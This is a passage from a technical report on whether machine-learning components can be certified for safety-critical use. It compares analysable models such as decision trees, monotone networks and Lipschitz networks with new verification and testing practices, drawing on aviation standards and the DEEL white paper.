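# Can machine-learning components be certified by choosing analysable models or by changing engineering and certification practice?

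## What certification demands and why learned components do not fit it

Certification is a formal decision, based on evidence, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. An airliner must be certified before it carries passengers. Trains, cars and medical devices are subject to similar decisions, which some sectors call approval or clearance. The decision covers the whole system, but much of the evidence concerns its parts. Engineers have established methods for producing this evidence for software, but they devised them for programs that people specify and then write line by line. For a learned component, developers instead gather examples, and a training procedure fits the component's behaviour to them.

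In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a French working group (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) examined how this difference affects certification and asked whether industry could overcome the difficulties "by selecting appropriate ML techniques, or by adopting new engineering or certification practices". The group belonged to DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme, and worked at IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology institute in Toulouse. Its members came from organisations including Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental and the railway operator SNCF, so the white paper reflects the judgement of people who have to get products past an assessor. The paper is based on analysis and other people's results, and the group calls it a snapshot of work in progress.

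They considered only offline supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its right answer and learning ends before the system enters service, leaving the component fixed. This excluded systems that learn by trial and error or keep learning in use. They also left out cybersecurity. They set no limit on criticality, so functions whose failure would be most dangerous were in scope.

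This report considers two routes to certifying machine-learning components. On the model-choice route, a developer picks a type of model whose form lets engineers prove or inspect the required properties, then finds out which problems it can handle. On the practice route, the developer keeps the best-performing model and changes how engineers specify, verify and contain it, and how they argue that it is safe.

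### How aviation certifies software

Engineers start by asking what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or misbehaved, and they grade the effects by severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the grades and the maximum probability allowed for each kind of failure. The grade also determines a development assurance level, from E (lowest) to A (highest), although a design with suitable backups can sometimes justify a lower level for one part.

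| Failure condition | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
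| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, or one in a billion, comes from rough arithmetic that Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* and the International Federation of Airworthiness both explain. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flying hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per ten million hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable.

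Nobody applies the 10⁻⁹ figure to software itself, because a faulty line of code goes wrong whenever, and only when, certain conditions arise, rather than wearing out at a measurable rate as a valve does. The FAA accordingly distinguishes errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, from the failures they can cause. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the applicant may rely on development assurance, a set of planned activities to find and correct errors, with a rigour that depends on how severe the possible effects are. The safety case therefore includes a level of rigour for software where it would include a failure rate for a pump. The premise, according to Delseny and colleagues, is that stricter rules leave fewer faults, and that the risk from those that remain is acceptable.

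The activities themselves stand in DO-178C, which *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes as the primary document by which American, European and Canadian authorities approve airborne software. Two of them matter most here, and a small function shows how they work. Suppose that a vehicle has to estimate its own braking distance. On a level surface, physics gives

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

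where $v$ is speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and ground, and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 20 metres per second on a dry surface, with $\mu = 0.7$, the answer is about 29 metres. On a wet one, with half the friction, it is about 58.

The first activity is requirement tracing. For example, one requirement might be that the program must use the lower friction value whenever the surface sensor reports water. An engineer links that requirement to a more detailed design requirement, to the line of code that switches the value, and to a test that feeds in a wet reading and checks that the result is 58 metres. An assessor can follow the links down to confirm that every requirement was implemented and tested, or up from any line of code to find out why it is there.

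The second is structural coverage. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code they exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, and level A adds that they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the wet-surface line never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for. Coverage is useful because the code's structure mirrors its behaviour, with different cases usually handled by different branches.

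Certification requirements differ in other sectors. Carmakers must show that a new vehicle type conforms to regulations. They also voluntarily adopt ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the function cannot handle the situation. European railways require an independent assessor's report on the safety case, and one accepted argument is that the new system is at least as safe as a comparable existing one. In the United States, the maker of a medical device often obtains clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An assessor in one of these sectors could therefore reject evidence that would be enough to certify a component in another.

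### What training produces

Training begins with a set of examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and a function $f_w$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. A loss function $L$ scores how far an answer is from the right one. The training procedure searches for weights that make the average loss over the $N$ examples small:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

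A safety engineer cares instead about the expected loss over the situations in which the component will operate. Nobody can compute this loss directly, because nobody knows the exact distribution of those situations.

A car might have two learned components. One estimates braking distance from four readings: speed, slope, surface wetness and brake temperature. Its developers trained it on recorded stops because hot brakes and mixed surfaces make the textbook formula unreliable. It is a small neural network with two layers of 16 units and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has 369 adjustable numbers in total. The other component searches camera images for pedestrians, taking in around a million pixels and using millions of weights.

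### Where the method breaks

The first difficulty is specifying what the component should do, before any code exists. For the estimator, an engineer can write requirements that apply to every input: the estimate must never be less than the real distance, and it must not decrease when speed rises and everything else stays the same. For the detector, Delseny and colleagues tried the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, but this excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" means defining what counts as a person in an array of pixels, and each further definition raises the same problem. In practice, the labelled images take the place of a definition. They conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification, so it must meet the standards for one, including completeness. Any gap in the images is then a gap in the requirements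 that the written documents will not reveal.

Certification also requires developers to trace code to requirements. No one can usefully tell an assessor which requirement the estimator's 212th weight serves, since every weight contributes to nearly every output. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) locates the certification gap at this step, where lines of code no longer map onto requirements in a straightforward way. Delseny and colleagues suggest that the weights and the network's structure could themselves count as detailed requirements, which would partly close the gap. The code then traces to the weights, and existing standards can govern how programmers implement them. But the gap moves up a level, because an assessor still has no chain of reasons to follow from "detect pedestrians" to several million numbers. The assessor also still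 cannot tell whether the component does anything that nobody asked for.

Coverage fails for a simpler reason. The estimator performs the same multiplications and additions for a wet downhill stop as for a dry level one. A single test, or at most a handful, runs every line and takes every branch, and the report reads 100 per cent while almost all the behaviour remains unexamined. Covering each weight in turn would not help either, as Delseny and colleagues point out, because behaviour depends on all the weights together. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many units a set of tests activates, but in 2021 the working group still listed a suitable coverage measure among its open problems. (This objection applies to neural networks. A decision tree written out as code does have branches that correspond to cases.)

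The last mismatch concerns errors. In conventional software, an error is a defect that engineers remove once they find it. A trained model keeps some errors however carefully it was built. Even the best function the chosen type of model can represent may not match reality, the training examples are only a sample, and training may not find the best weights. Delseny and colleagues note that ISO 26262 allows for random errors in hardware but treats software errors as systematic, meaning that each has a cause that a design change would eliminate. In their view, a learned component has both random and systematic errors.

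A frozen pedestrian detector with a fixed calculation gives the same answer to the same image every time, but which images it will receive on the road is a matter of chance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint on aviation rules and AI governance, argues that neural networks break the assumption that the same input always yields the same output. That is true of systems that draw their output partly at random, as chatbots do, but not of this detector. The preprint also quotes a remark that fits the detector better, from CoDANN II, part of a series of studies on neural networks by the European regulator EASA and the company Daedalean: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

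If errors are inevitable, someone has to decide how many are tolerable, and error rates per image have to be converted into failure rates per hour. The white paper gives the example of a detector that gets one obstacle in a thousand wrong. In a city, where it has to recognise an obstacle every minute, it would fail 0.06 times an hour. On a country road, with one obstacle an hour, the rate would be 0.001, sixty times lower. A failure rate is therefore meaningless without a stated operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component has to work. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is not a rule for cars, but as a yardstick it would allow the city detector about one error in 60 billion obstacles, if every error led straight to a catastrophe. Errors also differ in severity. Missing a pedestrian is catastrophic, while braking hard for nobody is a lesser hazard, but the usual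 loss functions weight the two equally.

From this Delseny and colleagues draw a distinction that decides how much conventional rigour can achieve:

- If the model's own error rate is well above what the system can tolerate, tidier engineering of the component is beside the point. Something independent of the model has to catch its errors.
- If the two are of the same order, model errors and engineering faults both count, and together they must stay within the accepted risk.
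- If the model's error rate is far below the tolerable level, the ordinary engineering faults dominate, and the existing standards will do.

A detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand clearly belongs in the first group for any car that brakes without a driver's help.

### Certifying a process or certifying properties

Most current standards, including DO-178C, support process-based certification. The developer completes prescribed activities, and the assessor takes their completion as assurance that the product meets its requirements. This evidence is weak for learned components because the prescribed activities do not include collecting data, labelling it or choosing a model. One remedy is to prescribe new activities, an approach engineers call learning assurance. The European standards body EUROCAE is drafting an aviation standard for it, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026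 according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*.

Under property-based certification, the developer demonstrates by whatever means that the product has certain properties. The FAA began exploring this in 2016 and by 2019 had arrived at three "overarching properties". Intent means that the defined function is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation matches the definition under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm. These properties are too abstract to use as they stand, and all three are hard to demonstrate for the pedestrian detector. Its intended function has no complete definition, so correctness can mean little more than agreement with the labels. For innocuity, nobody can identify which part of the network goes beyond what the definition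 requires.

The working group started with the property-based question of what properties a system with learned components should have. It chose eight: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. The members judged these necessary for their industries but not sufficient. They also acknowledged the standing objection that someone must show that the chosen properties together cover everything certification is for. There was no consensus on such a set when they wrote. They expected the eventual framework to mix the two forms of evidence.

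Either route can involve both forms of certification. A model whose structure guarantees a property suits property-based certification well, but a developer who chooses such a model, for example a decision tree, must still use a sound process to gather the data. A developer on the practice route may also prove properties of a large model, if a proof tool can handle it.

### Seven challenges and the route that addresses each

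Six of the eight properties were hard enough to count as challenges in themselves. The group added a seventh challenge, probabilistic assessment, and listed it first. Delseny and colleagues do not sort the challenges by route, but the remedies they discuss divide as follows.

| Challenge | What has to be shown | Help from model choice | Help from new practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How errors on a dataset translate into failures in service | Some: simpler models need less data for the same statistical guarantee | Better statistics; loss functions that weigh harm |
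| Resilience | That the system stays safe when the component errs | Little | Runtime monitors, redundancy, fallbacks |
| Specifiability | That the requirements capture the intended behaviour | None where the concept resists definition | Repeated refinement; datasets as part of the specification |
| Data quality and representativeness | That the data match the operational design domain | None | Sampling plans, data checks, expert review |
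| Explainability | That operators, investigators or assessors can understand the behaviour | Strong: a decision tree displays its own reasoning | Explanation tools for opaque models |
| Robustness | That similar inputs get equivalent answers, and abnormal ones do no harm | Strong for networks with limited sensitivity by construction | Training on disturbed inputs; detection of unfamiliar ones |
| Verifiability | That the component meets its requirements | Strong where the form guarantees the property | Proofs after training; new kinds of test |

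Model choice has most to offer on the last three rows, where new practice looked weakest in 2021. The working group judged that tools for explaining opaque models were not fully reliable. It also reported that researchers had broken each published defence against deliberately altered images within a few weeks. On the middle rows, new practice has more to offer than model choice, because a model's form does not affect the quality of its data. For example, a network that estimates braking distance can be built so that its estimate always rises with speed. If its developers recorded stops only on dry roads, its estimates for icy roads will still rise with speed but can be wrong by a factor of several.

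A developer can use both routes. A car could combine an analysable estimator, a model whose form allows a stated property to be read off or proved with practical effort, with an opaque detector. A runtime monitor, which is a separate component, would check the detector's inputs or outputs and could switch to a fallback. The routes can also be combined within a single function. Delseny and colleagues describe a conventional program that maintains safety while a learned one provides performance. They classify the automatic proof of a neural network as model choice because, in practice, the developer has to pick a network small enough for the proof to finish.

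The group favoured neither route. It wanted standards not to prescribe a particular model or training technique, and to let the depth of evidence depend on what the safety assessment requires of the component. If the assessment doesn't require explainability or robustness, the model may remain a black box. An assessor might also accept less evidence about the earlier steps if the developer can prove the top-level requirements at the end, but those steps need more evidence when final verification is weak. The braking-distance estimator could plausibly qualify for the lighter treatment, since its main requirements fit in two sentences. No such proof is available for the pedestrian detector, so its developer would need stronger evidence about the data and the training, and a surrounding system that can tolerate the detector's mistakes.

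## What can be proved from the form of a model

The best argument for choosing analysable models is that some types can be proved to have a property because of their form. The proof covers every input, including those no test would have reached. Delseny and colleagues call this provability by design. The developer must prove that a constraint on the model implies the property, and show that the trained model obeys the constraint. The alternative is to train a model first and then look for a proof that applies to its particular weights.

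The working group came to these models through what it called backward analysis. It started with models that have properties an assessor would want, then asked which problems they can solve, with what guarantees and within what limits. The usual order is to start with a problem and look for the model that performs best on it.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each step until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each comparison splits the input space along one axis, so each leaf corresponds to a box. Here is a very small tree for braking distance on a level road at speeds up to 20 metres per second, beside the textbook formula from the previous section.

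| Speed (m/s) | Surface | Tree's estimate (m) | Highest value of the formula in the box (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Dry | 8 | 7.3 |
| 0 to 10 | Wet | 15 | 14.6 |
| Above 10, up to 20 | Dry | 30 | 29.1 |
| Above 10, up to 20 | Wet | 59 | 58.2 |

Four comparisons prove that the tree never gives less than the formula. Two more (8 < 30 and 15 < 59) prove that a higher speed never produces a shorter estimate. The proof is complete, but the tree is crude. At 11 metres per second on a dry road, the formula gives 8.8 metres and the tree gives 30. A developer can narrow the gap by adding leaves, and a computer can still check them all.

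Trees also restore some of the tracing that is lost with neural networks. Delseny and colleagues point out that the decisions from root to leaf fully describe how the model works and can serve as detailed requirements for the programmer.

Robustness is just as easy to check for a single tree. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. For a given input, the algorithm measures the distance to every box with a different answer. The distance to the nearest one is the smallest change that would alter the output.

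Developers often prefer an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees, because it usually predicts better, but it is no longer easy to check. The output depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree, and a hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these combinations are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, but the verifier has to find out which. Chen and colleagues turn this into a problem about graphs. Each leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. The verifier then searches for sets of leaves, one from each tree, that are all joined to each other. In general this problem is NP-complete, a term explained below. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), it is NP-complete even if each tree contains only one question.

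Whether a computer can check every case depends heavily on the number of inputs. Those hundred trees contain 700 thresholds. If the braking estimator's four inputs share them equally, each input has 175 thresholds, and together they divide the input space into 176⁴ cells, a little under a billion. The ensemble gives a constant answer within each cell, so a computer can check them all. The same method is infeasible for a million pixels. Chen and colleagues likewise find a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, for problems with few dimensions. For larger problems they give only lower bounds on robustness, which improve the longer the algorithm runs.

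A developer can also choose an analysable model by restricting the ensemble itself. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* identifies a class of ensembles whose robustness a computer can verify in polynomial time, and trains models to belong to it. This restriction limits how the developer can combine the trees, but it bounds the time needed to verify them.

### Monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. A neural network is monotone if none of its weights are negative and its activation functions, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, never decrease. This can be proved layer by layer. Raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, so it cannot lower any of that layer's outputs. Those outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same reasoning applies to each later layer. If the output should fall as some input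 rises, as braking distance falls with better grip, the developer reverses the sign of that input first.

Take a network with two hidden units that estimates braking distance in metres from speed $v$ and surface wetness $w$, where $w$ runs from 0 (dry) to 1 (wet):

$$f(v, w) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v - 5) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v + 10w - 20) + 5$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the activation function from the previous section, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting the constants 5 and 20 inside the brackets does not change which way the function slopes. Suppose that an engineer wants the range of outputs for speeds from 10 to 20 and any wetness. The lowest output must occur where both inputs are lowest, and the highest where both are highest, so two evaluations, $f(10, 0) = 15$ and $f(20, 1) = 65$, give the whole range. Two evaluations would also be enough for a network of this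 form with a million weights.

The same method can compare the network with a reference formula. On a wet road, the network's lowest estimate for speeds between 10 and 11 metres per second is 15 metres, while the formula reaches 17.6 metres at the top of that range. These two numbers belong to different speeds, so they don't show that the network is ever too low. The slice is too wide to settle the question. If the engineer cuts the range from 10 to 20 into a hundred slices of 0.1 metres per second, the network's lowest estimate exceeds the formula's highest value in every slice, which proves that the network's estimate is never too low on a wet road in that range.

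Monotonicity also survives implementation unusually well. A processor rounds the result of each calculation, but rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a monotone network remains monotone as long as the processor performs the operations in a fixed order. Many other proofs have to be revised when a developer moves a model to cheaper hardware. Delseny and colleagues ask for a specific check that properties proved by design still hold after changes such as a move from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers.

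Requiring non-negative weights limits what a network can represent. With ReLU units, it can only produce convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises. That suits braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, but not a quantity that levels off. To overcome this limit, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes the Max-Monotone Network, which takes the minimum of several small monotone networks. The paper proves that such networks can approximate any monotone function, and uses them to learn barrier certificates, which are functions that show a system cannot leave its safe states.

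Forcing a model to be monotone doesn't help if the real relationship isn't monotone. For example, brakes may stop a car badly both when they are very hot and when they are very cold. Forcing the estimate to rise with temperature would then build in an error, so the engineer would have to leave that input unconstrained and couldn't use the two-corner method for it.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

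A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For a classifier, which gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest, this limit yields a radius within which no change to the input can alter the label. Let the margin be the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If an input moves by a distance $r$, the list of scores as a whole moves by at most $Lr$. The worst case for the margin is when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. Each then moves by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$, and the gap shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$. The label is therefore safe for any change smaller than

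$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Calculating it takes one run of the network and one division.

A useful value of $L$ is hard to obtain. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but the bound may be much higher than the network's true sensitivity. Ten layers that can each double a change give $L = 1024$, which shrinks the radius in the example to 0.0003. Delseny and colleagues report that estimates made after training become uninformative for deep networks. Developers can instead constrain every layer during training so that none amplifies a change, which makes $L$ at most 1.

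Even then, an assessor should work out how small a radius of 0.35 is for the pedestrian detector. If each of its million pixels has a brightness between 0 and 1, a change of 0.35 spread evenly over the image amounts to 0.00035 per pixel, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Brightening the whole picture by a single step, which nobody would notice, moves the image by about 3.9, eleven times the certified radius. The guarantee covers every disturbance within this radius, including ones an attacker might choose, but it does not cover a shadow or a turned head. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the detector misses a pedestrian with a margin of 0.5, it provably misses the same pedestrian in every image within the radius.

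### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process attaches an error bar to each of its predictions. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A covariance function $k$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and Delseny and colleagues cite the choice of this function as a way to make the model smooth by design. After fitting, the model gives a mean and a variance at each input $x$:

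$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1} k_x$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances among the training inputs, $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. About 95 per cent of the true values should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

That figure holds only if the developer has chosen the right covariance function and the noise is independent and normally distributed with the assumed variance. The formula for the error bars contains no measured outputs, so with fixed settings, surprising braking tests would leave the bars exactly as wide as unremarkable ones. If the tyres begin to ride up on standing water at some speed, braking distance jumps, and a model that assumes smoothness can give narrow error bars around wrong predictions on both sides of the jump. The proof is sound,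 but it establishes a probability under assumptions, whereas the proofs for trees and monotone networks cover every input without any assumption about the data.

### Finding a proof after training

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary neural network must prove things about the weights that training happened to produce. The network below has one input and two hidden units, and is small enough to work by hand:

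$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose that $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation starts from the range of the input and computes the range of each step of the network in turn. Each of the two units has an output in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation treats the units as independent, although they share an input and can never both be positive. Bound propagation is sound, because it never proves a false claim, but incomplete, because it can fail to prove a true one.

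Case splitting recovers the lost information. If $x$ is zero or positive, the second unit gives zero and the output is $x$, which lies in [0, 1]. If $x$ is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is $-x$, which is also no more than 1. One split therefore gives the exact range, [0, 1], and proves the requirement. In general, each ReLU unit is either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, giving zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, only linear equations remain, which computers solve quickly. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

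To organise the search, the engineer gives a satisfiability solver the opposite of the requirement, for instance that some $x$ in the range gives an output above 1.5. The solver either finds such an $x$, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to work with ReLU units. It represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to break the ReLU relation temporarily while the solver repairs other violations.

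They illustrate the method on the two-unit network above, searching for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. All the variables start at zero. The solver raises the network's output to 0.5, and then the first unit's output to match. That unit's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This forces $x$ to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5, for which its output of zero is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found an answer without needing a split.

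Katz and colleagues' solver splits on a unit only after repairing it several times (five in their implementation). Between repairs, it tightens the bounds on each variable. If these bounds force a unit's input to be positive, the unit is active in every remaining case and needs no split.

Exact arithmetic was too slow, so the program that produced the proof used rounded numbers, with checks that kept the accumulated error small. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness, which limits how far an assessor can trust the proof. The program can also only check properties that are combinations of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs.

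### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz and colleagues also argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

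The argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

The result is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds the results of $n$ such clauses can output $n$ only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

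The original proof had gaps. For example, it did not limit how many digits a candidate solution might need. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Separately, they showed that it is NP-hard for networks in which every weight and bias is either zero or one of two fixed values, one negative and one positive. They also showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded.

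NP-completeness describes how verification time grows in the worst case, not the size at which networks become too large to verify. Any such limit has to come from experience with actual tools. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore wrong to infer from NP-completeness that formal verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Katz and colleagues expected poor performance in the worst case, but found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

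The braking-distance estimator shows how little the theorem can matter for a small component. Its 32 hidden units have about 4.3 billion combinations of states, but most of them can't occur because the network has only four inputs. The 16 units in the first layer divide the four-dimensional input space into at most 2,517 pieces, and the second layer divides each of those into at most 2,517 smaller ones. That makes at most 6.3 million pieces, and the network is linear on each. To prove that the estimate never falls as speed rises, a program only has to check the sign of one coefficient per piece.

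This kind of enumeration quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the running time of brute-force enumeration scales with the number of inputs essentially as well as any general method's can. The paper supports choosing analysable models, recommending training methods that guarantee efficient verification or special architectures such as input-convex networks, whose outputs are convex functions of their inputs.

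In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds networks from 3-SAT formulas so that the gap between a safe and an unsafe network grows with the number of clauses. Small random noise on every weight then almost never changes whether the network is safe, so the hard cases do not depend on weights that line up exactly. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. But this result allows an adversary to choose difficult starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

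A certification project therefore can't be sure how long verification will take or whether it will produce a verdict. An incomplete method such as bound propagation always finishes quickly but may return no verdict, while a complete method always returns one eventually but can take an unpredictable amount of time. Katz and colleagues ran the same query about aircraft collision avoidance on networks of identical size, and it succeeded on 41 but timed out on four. A developer who retrains a component to fix one fault could therefore be unable to repeat a proof that previously took minutes. Properties that hold by design don't carry this risk, since every retrained version has them.

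### Readable models and provable models

The best-known argument for simple models concerns explanation and has little to do with verification algorithms. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to training an opaque model and then using a second method to explain it. She argued that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't tell when.

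Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least where the inputs are structured and meaningful. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted it about as well. She expected such results because, when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

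Critics have doubted both the need for interpretability and its benefits. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the same year that medicine often relies on treatments that trials have shown to work, although nobody understands how they do. He thought evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the benefits by having people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake.

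The claim about accuracy is also weakest for raw images. Rudin pointed to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are stored parts of training images. A user can then see, for example, which stored image of a wing the network matched to the wing of the bird in the picture. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that slight noise or image compression could make such a network match parts that look nothing alike to a person.

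Rudin's definition of an interpretable model covers both a model that a person can use and understand and one that obeys known structure such as monotonicity. Certification has to separate the two. A monotone network with thousands of weights and the ensemble with a billion cells are each provable in one important respect, but no one can read them. Users may be able to read a prototype network, but they can't prove by reading it how it will treat the next image. A small decision tree is both readable and provable. Readability helps an engineer investigate an accident or an expert spot a rule that makes no physical sense. It cannot replace a proof, because a person who reads a model may overlook something. But a proof is not enough if a pilot has to understand a warning within seconds.

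### Whether the proved property is the one safety needs

All these guarantees limit how a model can misbehave, but they don't show that it has learned the task, and no advance in algorithms will change that. A network that always reports "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust, since no change to the image can alter its output. It is also monotone, and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Similarly, a braking-distance estimator that always outputs "one kilometre" never underestimates at ordinary road speeds, and its estimate never decreases as the car goes faster.

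To prove that a model performs its task, an engineer needs a mathematical specification of that task. Even the braking estimator has only a partial one. A computer can check that the estimate never falls as speed rises, because this requirement refers only to the model. But the estimate must also never be less than the real braking distance, which depends on the road. The proofs above substitute the textbook formula for the real distance, but developers chose a learned component because that formula is unreliable. They can prove only that the model agrees with some reference, and other evidence must show that the reference is safe.

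Physical knowledge can narrow this gap. Delseny and colleagues describe work by François Malgouyres and others that builds overestimation into models of monotone quantities. For example, if braking distance always rises with speed, the distance measured for a stop at 20 metres per second is an upper limit for every slower stop in the same conditions. A model that always outputs the measured distance from some faster stop therefore can't underestimate. The proof depends partly on how well the engineers ran their tests, because the measurements must be accurate and the conditions must be the same.

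The pedestrian detector's task can't be defined in terms of pixels, so a verifier has no specification to check the output against. Engineers can prove that the detector's label stays the same for every image within a small distance of one that a person has labelled. But these regions cover a tiny share of the images a camera might record, and the proof relies on the person's label being correct. A second network could check the output, but it would also need to be certified.

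Simulated images partly solve this problem. When a program draws a scene, the position of each figure is known, so an engineer can state requirements in terms of position, size and lighting. Any proof would then apply only to simulated images. Delseny and colleagues suggest using simulation to produce test cases with known answers, but warn that someone must also ask how well the simulation represents the real world.

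## What testing can show about rare failures

When there is no specification to prove, as with the pedestrian detector, a developer has to rely on tests, giving the component inputs with known answers and counting its mistakes. This works for a model of any size because the tester doesn't need to look inside it. The rarer the failures are supposed to be, the more tests are needed, and the rarest require far more than anyone can run.

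### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose that a component fails on each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$, which is never more than $e^{-pN}$. If that chance is below some small number $\alpha$, a component this bad would rarely have passed, so the tester can rule out that value of $p$. Setting $e^{-pN} = \alpha$ gives the limit

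$$p \le \frac{-\ln \alpha}{N}$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$. For 95 per cent confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the limit is three divided by the number of trials. A detector that gets 30,000 independent inputs right has an error rate of at most $10^{-4}$ per input. If it makes one mistake, the tester needs about 47,000 inputs to support the same claim.

The formula also works for hours of operation. Here is what it demands for each of aviation's failure conditions.

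| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one aircraft flying non-stop | Time with 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
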